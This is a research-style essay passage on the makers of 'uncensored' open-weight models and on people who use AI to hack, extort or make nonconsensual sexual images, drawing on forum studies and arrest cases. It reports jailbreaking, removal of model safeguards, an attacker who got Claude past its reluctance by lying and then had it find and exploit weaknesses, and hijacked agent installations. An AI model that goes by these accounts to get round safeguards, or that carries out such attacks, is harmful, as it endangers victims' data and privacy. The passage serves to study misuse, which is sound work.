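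The few such models greatly affect estimates of how popular uncensored models are. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone accounts for 20 million of those. Sokhansanj's data end two months later but show only 43 million downloads across 8,608 entries. A single popular ordinary model alone had 38 million.

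His count, by contrast, may include role-play models that never had their safeguards removed, because he searched for "roleplay" as well as for words that makers use to advertise missing safeguards.

| Count | Data up to | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Any model without effective safeguards, and copies | 11,598 |
| Lin and colleagues, without compressed copies | July 2025 | Any model without effective safeguards | about 2,950 |
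| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Entries matching certain words, including "roleplay", and copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs, originals | March 2026 | Models whose safeguards somebody removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, everything | March 2026 | Originals, copies, blends and harmful training data | 12,360 |

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards in July 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 12,360 in March, because tags miss many models that a broader search would find. According to WYSU, the number of models of one common uncensored type listed on the site grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026.

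Removing safeguards clearly makes models more compliant, but quite a few "uncensored" models still refuse some requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models, which complied with 80% of them on average, while five unaltered models complied with 19%. Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models on a different set of requests and got answers 69% of the time, compared with 23% for ordinary models.

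Downloads are even more concentrated than production. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts served 86% of downloads. Judging by their names, most of the accounts belonged to individuals and small teams, not institutions. The same person may be counted more than once, though, since anyone who moves to a new computer may download the same model again.

### What do people build with them?

10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. Another 92 applications, or about 6%, were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Only nine were dedicated to generating malware.

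The survey classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, probably its most alarming figure. The category includes programs for hacking, fraud and malware, but also programs for content that "specifically exploits" the lack of safeguards, which could describe a great deal of pornography. Not all 411 can be for criminal hacking, because even if every cybersecurity tool and malware generator were malicious, they would make up only 266 of them.

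10a Labs called the other 75% ambiguous. That category would presumably include a program that uses an uncensored model to summarise somebody's tax documents.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing possible applications on GitHub and agreed on 229 that ran on uncensored models. They judged most benign and 14, or 6%, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and none was for hacking. The role-play group did include a chatbot that imitates Hitler.

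I would give the 6% more weight as a classification, because people read the programs and had to agree on how to classify them. But the sample is smaller and older, and 10a Labs searched more widely, so it may have found kinds of application that Lin and colleagues missed. Both figures also leave out anyone who keeps their program private. That probably excludes more fraudsters, who have little reason to publish their tools for free, than people who make frightening-looking hacking chatbots to impress others.

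Most of the applications probably have few users. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of about seven each. Users can give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval.

Lin and colleagues found 3,446 models whose makers' labels advertised adult role-play, about eight times as many as the 413 advertising offensive cybersecurity. But among the applications in the 10a Labs survey, cybersecurity tools outnumbered role-play programs. One likely reason is that a person who wants an erotic story only needs an ordinary chat window, while a hacking tool has to connect the model to other software. Redistributors may also have copied popular role-play models many times, along with their labels.

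### What the makers say

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, was one of the earliest prominent makers of models without safeguards, and he created the family of models that now powers 30% of the applications. His *Uncensored Models* (2023) gives several reasons for removing safeguards. He thought that refusals reflected American popular culture and OpenAI's politics, and that every group deserved its own model. He also thought that refusals got in the way of novelists writing murderous characters, people who enjoy erotic role-play, and anyone merely curious about something dangerous.

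His most memorable argument was about ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." His toaster and car did what he wanted, and he didn't see why a model should be different. He closed with a list of benefits that began with science and freedom and ended with "sexy stories and the lulz", meaning laughs, often at somebody's expense.

One reader replied that, whatever his arguments, he obviously just wanted the erotic role-play. This was unfair as an argument, and the reader had no way of knowing, but it is reasonable to wonder about the motives of anyone who defends on principle something they also enjoy. Gordon's virus writer, for example, admitted he had been lying when he said his viruses were for educational purposes.

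Hartford's position was more moderate than his slogans. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media (*Andreessen Horowitz Funds 'Uncensored' AI*), referring to the training that makes models refuse. He wanted whoever ran a service to choose its rules, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have their own. This doesn't address people who run a model at home, who would be choosing the rules meant to restrain them. 404 Media tested one of his models, which gave a suicide hotline number at first but described suicide methods when the user insisted.

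The programmer who wrote the one-command tool also talks about control, but in more political terms. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate" he doesn't want to work in. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power for good. He was working on ways to keep his tool available if sites took uncensored models down. He told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine".

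Some people who remove safeguards present the work as a technical matter. In a Hugging Face guide that more than 900 users upvoted, Labonne (2024) called refusal training "crucial for preventing misuse" but complained that it made models less flexible. An AI researcher whose work helped make the removal methods possible told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about the results.

None of these people says he did it for recognition, though few people would. Makers can get recognition on the site, where every model's page shows how many people have downloaded and liked it. They also compete to have their models refuse less. One told potential users that his altered GLM-5.3 refused 7.5% of harmful requests. Someone who wanted status would need a score like that, but a maker could also use it to help people choose a model, to beat other makers or to attract customers, so it doesn't prove a status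 motive.

Other makers advertise their models for attacking computers. Stokel-Walker found one such model whose creators said they had got it to produce working ransomware. The claim could be an honest pitch to professional security testers, a pitch to criminals, or showing off, which virus writers did in public but often dropped in private. Hugging Face had removed one model with a similar description in October but left others up.

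### Who gets paid?

Hartford received some support for his work. His profile asked for donations, and in 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the computing that one of his projects needed. The firm took no share in the project, but it could choose whether he thanked it publicly, and it planned a dinner where the people it funded could meet. So he got resources, recognition and useful contacts for something he had apparently been doing anyway. The paid commission from Venice.ai came later.

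By 2026, removing safeguards had also become a business. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up in Palo Alto that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security testers, content moderation teams, researchers and defence contractors. Wright (October 2026) reported that the start-up launched a cheaper version the same week developers were rushing to fix two serious flaws in the software behind most websites.

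Few businesses sold uncensored models so openly a year earlier. In October 2025, Sokhansanj looked through a large marketplace for hosted models and found one uncensored model among 529.

People were already making money from applications, however. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and about 70% of them charged users. Thirty-seven of the sites offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had over 14,000 active users and subscriptions starting at $19.99 a month. It had also reportedly offered role-play about child sexual abuse, and some users tried to get around its rules against this.

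The makers of the models often got none of this money. About a quarter of the uncensored models behind these websites had licences that forbade commercial use, and 25 of the 52 websites used one anyway. Some makers may have inherited the licence from the original developer rather than chosen it. Even so, someone who gives a model away for fun or for a cause can end up supplying somebody else's business without agreeing to it.

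Lin and colleagues also found free help on three underground forums. Most of the 32 posts they collected there promoted applications, but in the others, experienced users taught beginners to build their own alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. Teaching strangers for free can earn someone respect in almost any community, including a criminal one.

### What the virus writers would have recognised

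Several of these reasons resemble those of the virus writers Gordon studied. They said that information should be free, and that whoever ran a virus was responsible for the damage. Hartford likewise tells users that they are responsible for what they do with a model, as they would be with a knife. The dislike of being refused is also similar to the defiance that Pliny and some virus writers described.

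The argument that a computer should do what its owner wants is new. Virus writers could hardly have made it, since their programs spread by doing things that owners didn't want. Someone who removes the safeguards from a model on their own machine has a much better claim to be harming nobody, at least until they publish the modified model.

Uncensored models also differ from viruses in being useful to the people who make them. A virus was of almost no use to its writer, so people who wrote one without being paid must have been after something like enjoyment, recognition or revenge. An uncensored model can write a violent novel, answer an embarrassing medical question or play a role in a sexual fantasy. Many makers may therefore just want the model, like the people who jailbroke chatbots to get specific information, and may not be hobbyists who enjoy removing the safeguards.

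If developers released models that rarely refused requests, people who remove safeguards to get content the models would otherwise refuse to produce, or because they object to corporate control, would have less reason to do so.

Getting paid for this work is less new than it seems, since hobbyists had already made money from booters (services that knock targets offline for a fee) and malware. But those trades were mostly illegal, while someone who makes uncensored models can take a commission under their own name, accept a grant from a famous investor and list the work on their CV.

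We don't know how common each motive is. Nobody seems to have studied the makers as Gordon studied virus writers, so we have statements from only a handful of people out of more than a thousand. Those few are also unusually prominent, articulate and practised at defending what they do. The roughly 645 people who uploaded only one model may have had no philosophy of censorship.

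## Who has used AI models to harm other people, and what did they want?

People who make uncensored models often explain themselves in public, but people who use a model to rob or humiliate somebody have good reason to keep quiet. We know about them mainly from forums where criminals talk to each other and from a few cases in which police or researchers identified the culprit. These two kinds of evidence seem to conflict on how much AI helps beginners.

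### What members of crime forums made of AI

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has collected more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels about cybercrime, covering over 15 years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched this collection for AI-related words and found 97,895 discussions that began between the release of ChatGPT and December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of these, and one of them read over 20,000 more. They relied on their own reading because the open-weight model they used to sort the discussions by theme nearly always picked the wrong one. Anyone can join these forums, and the members include small-time fraudsters, people who cheat at video games and beginners who want to learn to hack.

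Until the end of 2025, the beginners got very little out of AI. Many asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone described achieving anything with one. Reviewers complained that the code didn't work unless the user already knew enough to fix it. After one much-publicised product closed, people who said they were its developers admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J, an old open-weight model. Criminals could have used a model without safeguards for free all along, but it was not much use to them, probably because it wasn't very good.

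Script kiddies, novices who attack with tools made by others, also have an easier option than getting a chatbot to write an attack. The forums are full of ready-made ones, which sellers often give away once they work less well. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, another replied that if future malware was like this, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

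Jailbreaking also became less rewarding. By late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for the main hosted models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody can update the user's copy, but they found these models slow, demanding to run and much less capable. Hughes and colleagues take this as good evidence that safeguards on hosted models hold beginners back, even though determined people get around them. The complaint about quality quickly became outdated, at least for people who can run the largest open-weight models.

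Hughes and colleagues then extended the study to 10 July 2026. From January, AI coding tools, above all Anthropic's Claude, spread through the underground much as they did through ordinary software companies. Members mostly used them for routine programming that legal businesses also need. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of the tools. Others announced programs they had finished with AI, then found they couldn't make any money from them. The researchers concluded that the tools worked well only for people who were already skilled. They read fewer discussions for this part of the study, about 575.

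AI made more difference to schemes that need volume more than technical skill, such as websites filled with adverts, large numbers of fake social media accounts, and romance scams. One man who sold sexual content under a false identity said he answered customers in a cloned voice and, if they were still suspicious, made a fake video call. Some members thought AI had also hurt romance scams, because potential victims were now turning to chatbots for romance.

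Nearly everyone in these discussions who had found a use for AI wanted money, often in small amounts. Some schemes brought in a few hundred dollars a week. Hughes and colleagues describe how talk in the fraud forums has slowly shifted from hacking skills to small-time marketing jargon, so a visitor is more likely to read about sales figures than about how a system works.

### Why join a forum when a chatbot can teach you?

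Hughes and colleagues think newcomers to the forums want company and an identity as much as they want knowledge, so they doubt that AI models will replace the forums as places to learn, even if the models can explain how to hack. Members objected when forum owners added chatbots or when other members posted AI-written text. One said that plenty of websites already had chatbots, and that he came to the forum to talk to people.

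The same idea helps explain why Dark AI was so popular with people who did nothing with it. Members wrote long threads speculating about its future and pasted in conversations where a chatbot discussed crime in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues compare this to buying hacking gadgets or installing an operating system that hackers are known to use. Such activities let people enjoy being hackers together and have little to do with committing crimes. The isolated gamers the National Crime Agency described seem to have wanted something similar.

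AI is a less reliable way to win recognition. On programming forums, many members claimed they could spot AI-written code, and its use was controversial because they valued the craft. Others argued that directing an AI well also takes skill and creativity. A beginner who shows off an attack that a model wrote may therefore be mocked instead of admired. That could deter some people who hack for status, though it would not deter those whose friends can't tell that a model wrote the attack.

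The argument about company is plausible and fits the older interviews with hackers, but forums are a poor place to test it because people who join a forum presumably like company. Someone who only wants to know how to break into a server can now ask a model instead of joining a forum. Even if thousands of people did that, the forums would still be full of members who say they value human contact.

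### A boy who could log in

On 4 November 2025, between 5 p.m. and 8:46 p.m., somebody cancelled 46,812 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, a Japanese anime streaming service, at a rate of about 200 a minute. Tokyo police later arrested a 15-year-old, who admitted doing it and said he had no grudge against the company, according to *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service*.

The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that, according to police, the boy found a flaw by studying the data that passed between his computer and the service, then used ChatGPT, a hosted model, to develop a program that automated the attack. The boy described a smaller role for ChatGPT. According to Hiru News' *Teen accused of deleting 46,000 anime accounts*, he said he had written the code himself, found that it ran slowly, and asked ChatGPT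 to help him finish it in another programming language.

The teenager's version is believable because he had taught himself to code in elementary school and had found the flaw himself, though a teenager might well exaggerate his own contribution. If his version is right, he could have carried out the attack without AI, but more slowly.

His stated motive was that "there were many accounts I could log into", which is the closest any of these cases comes to breaking things for fun. But if he had only been curious whether the flaw worked, one account would have been enough. After the company blocked him, he changed his internet address about 30 times so that he could continue, according to the games site Automaton. He seems more likely to have enjoyed the scale of what he was doing, or the contest with the people trying to stop him, and to have given little thought to the subscribers.

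Japanese police have arrested teenagers over AI-assisted hacking. The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) describes three students aged 14 to 16 who met through online games and allegedly committed crimes with a program they had made using generative AI. Police also accused a 17-year-old in Osaka of taking about 7.25 million customer records with a program that ChatGPT had helped him write, according to Particle News' *Tokyo Police Arrest 17-Year-Old in Kaikatsu Club App Breach*. Neither report gives a motive, and the teenagers' ages are not enough to conclude that they did it for fun.

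### An amateur who let Claude do the work

The clearest case of a beginner using AI to do something he could not have done alone is that of a young man in Ethiopia. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes how he broke into other people's servers and ran Claude on them. The owner of one server contacted OALABS, a group of security researchers, who obtained everything the hacker had typed. He had carelessly included a request to edit his CV, which gave his name and location.

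His instructions were full of typos and often as vague as "recon this", which means scouting a target for weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), Claude then found weak points in the victims' systems, wrote and ran programs to exploit them, and copied out the data. When Claude was reluctant, he usually got it to help by lying about why he was asking.

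One man who used Claude accessed data from at least 14 companies and tried and failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. We have to infer his motive from what he typed, and it was probably money. Claude also estimated for him what he could earn from his victims through theft, extortion or selling their data.

Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are both hosted, so their providers could in principle have noticed him and closed his account. But he also had archived copies of other people's Claude installations, and Help Net Security reports that he seems to have hijacked such installations regularly. If these were still logged in to their owners' accounts, closing one would have punished its owner instead of him, and he would have switched to another.

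### A man in Seoul with "no computing background"

In October 2026 police in Seoul announced that they had arrested seven people for breaking into about 90 organisations and stealing over 8.2 million records. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) lists hospitals, universities, golf courses and private tutoring schools among the victims, and some of the schools' records were about children. The alleged ringleader is 32, studied arts and sports, and told investigators he had learned to hack from YouTube videos and blogs.

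The man had no computing degree, but he had carried out simulated attacks for a security company from 2019 to 2022. Police say he learned to hack in that job, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). His experience gives reason to doubt the view of some journalists, such as 박 (2026) in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*, that the case is a sign that anyone can now hack.

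AI still seems to have greatly increased how much he could do. For about a year he used an ordinary scanning program to look for weak websites. At the end of August 2026 he started using an AI coding agent and an autonomous system that companies use to test their own security, and he allegedly broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. That leaves about 30 for the previous year, so he was breaking into companies roughly 16 times as fast. He may also have been working longer hours by then, but that probably doesn't explain most of the increase. Police said that an attack on this scale would once have taken a group of hackers.

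His alleged motive was money. The group demanded a total of 360 million won, roughly $250,000, from 38 of the victims, but may have received almost nothing. *KI-Hacker erbeutet 8,2 Millionen Datensätze für nur 210 Dollar* (Parzl, 2026) puts the ransom at $210, which fits the amount demanded only if it refers to what the victims paid. The article is a thin source for such a striking figure. News reports name the tools he used but not the model behind them, so we don't know whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

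### Can a beginner hack with AI now?

The cases of the boy and the man in Seoul fit the forum evidence better than a reader would expect from the headlines. Both already knew how to attack a computer system, and AI let them do it faster or more often. The amateur in Ethiopia is the counterexample to the claim that AI helps only skilled people.

He succeeded where forum members failed partly because he used a coding agent instead of an ordinary chatbot. With a chatbot, a beginner has to copy the code, run it, work out what went wrong and ask for a correction. Forum members said beginners got stuck at this stage because they couldn't tell which part had broken. A coding agent runs the code itself, reads the error and tries again, so the user still needs a goal but may not need to understand much about the code.

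Uplift means how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available, which for a beginner include the free tools on the forums. People with such tools were breaking into badly protected servers long before AI, so his 14 victims alone don't prove much uplift. Stronger evidence is that Claude wrote attacks to suit the weaknesses it found. A script kiddie can't do that and has to look for victims who are vulnerable to an existing script.

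Forum posts probably miss people like him. Members who find a working method have little reason to share it, and serious criminals often talk in private groups. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody would be selling tools or lessons on the forums, as happened with earlier techniques. That argument is good for tools that take some learning, but weaker for a coding agent that anyone can subscribe to and instruct in two words, because there is less to sell. A beginner whose agent solves his problems also has less reason to ask a forum for help, so the people who gain most from AI may be the least likely to show up in the data.

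Cases like these show what one person managed to do, but not how many others tried and gave up. Journalists are also more likely to report a teenager's arrest if he used ChatGPT, even when ChatGPT wasn't essential. Investigators tend to find careless people, such as the man who asked an AI model to check his CV. Many victims don't come forward either. In the Seoul case, only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported any damage when police announced the arrests.

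These cases are especially weak evidence about open-weight models. The boy and the amateur both used hosted models. Perhaps most attackers do, because hosted models are better and need no setup. But attacks with open-weight models leave no records with a provider, so we would see few such cases whether they were rare or hard to detect. Researchers' counts of uncensored models and malicious applications don't resolve this, because they measure what is available, not who has been hurt.

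The forum data also end on 10 July 2026, seven weeks before the man in Seoul is said to have started using AI. 유 (2026) reports in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* that the same kind of autonomous system was also used in recent thefts of data from the financial sector, so he was probably not the only attacker using it. Models have also improved since July.

The claim that beginners gain little from AI was probably right until the end of 2025, but it is too strong as of the end of 2026. At least one person with very little skill has broken into companies by giving an agent vague instructions. Most beginners may still fail, and nobody has shown that large numbers of them are succeeding.

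AI hasn't made the attackers in these cases rich. The theft of cryptocurrency failed, and the ransoms in Seoul may have come to very little. Hughes and colleagues argue that programming was never the main obstacle to making money from cybercrime, because a criminal also has to find customers, manage the work and get paid without being traced. Those obstacles should hold back thieves more than people who break things for fun, who don't need to get paid. The boy in Japan, for example, seems to have had everything he wanted once the accounts were gone.

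### Sexual images of real people

Hughes and colleagues advise governments not to panic about AI and hacking. They are more worried about harassment, particularly of women, including the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. These images belong in a separate category because whoever makes one has chosen a particular victim, which most virus writers never did, and needs almost no skill if a tool can generate it.

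People were selling AI-generated nudes well before the best-known scandals. In spring 2023 a forum member advertised that he and three partners had created an AI that could make any girl nude. He charged $1 for a picture, $8 for ten and $75 for 90. The seller wanted money, but we can't tell from the advert what his customers wanted or how many he had. Anyone who bought 90 pictures was probably not just acting on a grudge against one person.

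The tests that separate a prankster's motives also apply here. Suppose a boy makes a fake nude picture of a girl in his class. If he would be content to keep it to himself, his motive is probably sexual. If he would lose interest if he could never show it to his friends, he wants their recognition. If he would be disappointed if she never found out, he wants to hurt her. He may have all three motives, and the last two resemble those of people who break things for fun.

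We can't learn from crime forums how common any of this is among schoolmates, who don't need one if an ordinary app will do. We can't learn much about strangers from these forums either. In early 2026, people used X's hosted chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised and violent images of real people, and the scandal led to calls to ban X. Hughes and colleagues think mainstream tools and social media enable most of this harassment, and that specialist tools matter much less.

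They also think the old adverts show that safeguards were partly working, because nobody would pay for a picture that any chatbot would make on request. That is reasonable, though a dollar is a small obstacle, and some customers may have been paying to save themselves the trouble. The researchers propose tracking the price of such pictures as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, since a falling price would suggest that the pictures were getting easier to make.

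Open-weight image models matter most to people whom mainstream companies refuse to serve. Hughes and colleagues cite a study by Davy and Lundrigan of posts on dark-web forums, which found that people who share images of child sexual abuse were retraining AI models, partly to get around the models' restrictions. With open weights, they can do this cheaply on consumer hardware. These people know what they want and will go to a lot of trouble to get it. A company that tightened the restrictions on a hosted image generator might stop many casual users, including most of the boys showing off to their friends, without affecting these communities.

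## How well do hackers' motives predict the misuse of open-weight models?

People who use AI to rob companies or make fake nudes mostly seem to want money or sex, so research on hobbyist hackers may not help us much to predict what they will do. It should help more with people who jailbreak models or remove safeguards, because many of them resemble the earlier hobbyists. How much more it helps depends on whether people with similar motives behave similarly when the technology is different.

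### The case for the comparison

The argument for using the hacking record goes roughly like this:

1. Hobbyists hacked and wrote viruses mainly out of curiosity, for the challenge, for company and for recognition.
2. The same motives lead people to jailbreak AI models and remove their safeguards.
3. People with the same motives behave in similar ways, even with a different technology.
4. Similar behaviour does a similar amount of harm.

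The interviews with hackers support the claim about their motives reasonably well, though hackers may cite curiosity because it is a flattering answer, and the mix of motives varies between groups. For example, *Repeat victimization by website defacement* (2021) describes recognition as the most prominent motive among people who deface websites, some of whom leave their contact details on the page.

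There is also decent evidence that these motives carry over to AI, at least for people who share their work openly. Inie and colleagues compare jailbreakers with Robert Morris, with iPhone owners who unlocked their phones to change the background image, and with people who cracked the copy protection on games as a cat-and-mouse hobby. (They write that Morris released his worm "simply to see if it could be done", which is more than Morris himself had said fifteen years later.)

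Company and recognition also seem to matter to people who use open-weight models, much as they did to the virus writers and student hackers of earlier decades. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run these models on their own computers. When one member couldn't afford to train larger versions of a model, several others trained them on their own machines. Members also warmly thanked people for dull but useful work, such as comparing the quality of compressed models.

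Hughes and colleagues are more ambivalent about the comparison. They use research on hacker culture to explain how crime forums received AI, and they quote a member who described jailbreaking as "just social engineering", the hackers' term for tricking people into giving them access. But they suspect that the real innovation may be happening in other communities, such as those that experiment with AI models. If they are right, the main innovators may never have thought of themselves as hackers.

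The claims about behaviour and harm have much less support. Morris may have had similar motives to the thousands of virus writers whose programs barely spread, but his worm did far more harm. If motive predicted harm so poorly within hacking, we shouldn't expect hackers' motives to predict harm from open-weight models any better.

### Five predictions from the hacking record

If the comparison holds, we should see five patterns among people who misuse AI models. The evidence so far is patchy:

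| Prediction | Jailbreaking | Removing safeguards | Use against others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most participants are curious and harmless | Curious: borne out. Harmless: untested | Untested | Contradicted |
| Most stop early | Untested | Borne out | Untested |
| A few people produce most of the output | Untested | Borne out for copies, contradicted for originals | Untested |
| Sharing does more damage than the makers' own use | Untested | Untested | Borne out for sexual images |
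| Money arrives later | Borne out, but within months | Borne out | Contradicted |

Even among hackers, the claim that most are harmless is weaker than it sounds. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) found that about 63% of members who started discussions wrote only innocent or ambiguous opening posts, while more than a third wrote at least one about a crime. These figures cover only the 11% of members who started discussions, and someone who never mentions a crime may still commit one.

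More than half of the people in Grosse and Ebert's British survey said they were jailbreaking to explore what a chatbot could do, but nobody checked what they did with the chatbot's answers. We know even less about the typical maker of uncensored models. Most of the people we know to have used models against others weren't acting from curiosity.

The best evidence that hobbyists stop early comes from website defacers. *Heterogeneity in trajectories of cybercriminals* (van de Weijer, Holt and Leukfeldt, 2021) covers 66,553 hackers who reported 2.7 million attacks to the Zone-H archive between 2010 and 2017. Most were active for only a limited time, according to NSCR, a Dutch crime research institute. But the archive identifies hackers only by their chosen names, so someone who changed names would look like one hacker quitting and another starting.

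Interest in a particular cause can fade even faster. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (2025) reports that HackForums posts about the Israel-Gaza war rose to about 270 a day in October 2023, fell to around ten a day after one week, and had almost stopped after two weeks.

Most makers of uncensored models have published only one. This fits the prediction, but they may just be behaving like most people online, where stopping early is normal. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the median poster on that forum posted once, and that five posts were enough to put someone in the top 2%.

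About 2.9% of the defacers carried out 68.5% of the attacks, roughly 970 each, compared with 13 each for everybody else. NSCR notes that this is even more concentrated than in most studies of traditional offenders. The making of uncensored models is far less concentrated, since the busiest 2% of makers produced less than a third of the originals. Redistribution comes much closer to the defacers' pattern, with three accounts responsible for half of all copies. Repackaging is partly automated, which may explain the difference better than motive does.

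A few people can also account for much of the activity in groups that don't act for fun. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that 8.8% of users wrote 48.4% of the content on a set of dark-web fraud forums, where members presumably want money. These were the users who took part in at least three of the stages of fraud, which run from stealing card details to getting the money out, so they were probably unusually committed.

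The hacking record strongly supports the prediction about sharing. Mirai and the booters are part of the evidence, and *Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (Schneier, 2012) points to more, a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of 18 software flaws that attackers exploited before the public knew about them. After the flaws became public, the number of attacks using them rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Damage may have risen by less, since the earlier attackers may have chosen more valuable targets, but an increase that large would support the prediction even if each earlier attack did much more damage.

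The best evidence on sharing in AI concerns sexual images. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images of real people. They identified 24,105 AI-made images and videos. According to a commercial detection tool, one family of open-weight models produced 42% of the fully synthetic images, and another open-weight model produced two thirds of the videos. Members also shared links to 1,451 models adapted for sexual content, more than half of which imitated a particular person. The makers of these models could hardly have done as much with them in private as thousands of strangers did.

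Hacking took a long time to become commercial. Hughes and colleagues describe how the lone experimenters of the 1980s built their own tools and later hackers sold theirs. The tools were hard to use, so customers needed help, and eventually selling the finished attack as a service paid better. With jailbreaking, the same process took months. In early 2023, somebody on a crime forum was already advertising an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It probably happened faster because the market for criminal services already existed and only lacked a new product. Safeguard removal followed the older pattern more closely. Hobbyists worked in public for a couple of years before a start-up sold the result, whereas people who sold fake nudes wanted money from the beginning.

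Four of the five predictions therefore have some support for at least one kind of misuse other than jailbreaking. But early stopping and concentration also occur among people with quite different motives, so they are poor evidence that AI hobbyists resemble hackers.

### Natural language in place of skill

Inie and colleagues argue that jailbreaking is the first kind of computer hacking that requires only ordinary language. One of their interviewees set jailbreaking challenges for friends and family, which would have been strange to do with virus writing. They also point out that earlier tricks requiring little knowledge tended to be fairly harmless, such as disguising a few words to get a message past a spam filter.

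Learning to hack took months or years, which put off people with only a passing wish to hurt someone. It also brought beginners into groups where at least some members disapproved of destructive code. Someone who can ask a model for help can act without spending that time or meeting anyone who disapproves.

On the 4chan board, people could request an image without using a model themselves. They posted a photograph and hoped that a "wizard", the members' name for someone who can make such images, would do it for them. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% of them to a response, though their method probably missed some responses. The skilled members acted partly for recognition, much like the old hobbyists. But they served people with other motives, so the hobbyists' motives would have been a poor guide to who got hurt.

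### Private use with no audience

A virus writer who wanted recognition had to show somebody the virus, but many people run open-weight models at home so that nobody can see what they do. Members of r/LocalLLaMA said they wanted to keep their data from companies and to have a model that didn't change without warning. One used a local model in therapy work because patients' privacy required it.

Private use makes some harm less likely. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said that if a chatbot is rude and you're the only person who sees it, "who cares, right?" A person with no audience also has no reason to do something more spectacular each time. But nobody is there to object if curiosity turns into something worse, and researchers have no record of it.

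Some members still care about having an audience. Cui and colleagues identified 61 people on the 4chan board who posted at least five AI-made sexual images or videos under a consistent name. Together they made about a fifth of the total, and the busiest made 780. They appeared to want recognition, paying customers or both, since some used their free work as a portfolio for private commissions. But 91% of posts were anonymous, so most members weren't building a reputation there. The anonymity also makes it impossible to tell whether a few people made most of the images.

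### A tool with thousands of uses

A virus is designed to do a few specific things, so we can guess something about its author's intentions from the code. We can't do this with a language model, because people can use the same file to write a horror story or a threatening letter. Knowing why somebody downloaded it doesn't help much either, since people can change their minds.

Once hobbyists have a model running, switching it to a different use costs almost nothing. A member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that a large job cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Low costs encourage harmless experiments, which Lee and colleagues found were a major attraction. They would also make it easier for a hobbyist who fell out with a neighbour a year later to use the same model against them. A virus writer with the same grudge would usually have needed to write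 a different program, and might have calmed down before finishing it.

### Sexual content and dislike of censorship

Many users of open-weight models want sexual content from them, a motive that hardly any of the hackers in the older studies had. Members of r/LocalLLaMA complained about "paternalistic" safety filters, with one comparing a filtered model to a dull knife, and defended erotic role-play as a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

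Motives such as wanting erotic stories should last longer than curiosity. Someone who removes a model's safeguards to see whether it can be done may lose interest once it works, but most people who want erotic stories will want more than one. So if we judge by the history of hacking, we will probably underestimate the demand for uncensored models. We may also overestimate how much of that demand comes from a taste for breaking things. Most erotic role-play involves no real person and has no victim.

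The 4chan board is an exception. About three quarters of the requests were for images of people who weren't celebrities, which Cui and colleagues take as evidence that users mostly target people they know. The data don't establish this, because strangers with fewer than 10,000 followers also counted as non-celebrities. The researchers also found that 56% of the images themselves were of non-celebrities, which they contrast with 4.7% in earlier work. Some of this apparent shift must come from studying a different site, because one of the main sites in the earlier research allowed only celebrities.

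The rules that some image makers set are better evidence of personal targeting. One maker promised to favour requesters who gave a woman's name and explained who she was to them, even though a name isn't needed to alter a photograph. This person apparently enjoyed knowing that the victim was real and that the requester was betraying her, which is closer to everyday sadism than to curiosity or sexual desire alone.

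### Copies that nobody can recall

Viruses were hard to recall too, but they had to keep spreading to survive. A model can sit on a hard disk for years and still work as well as it did at first, although it will look weaker next to newer models.

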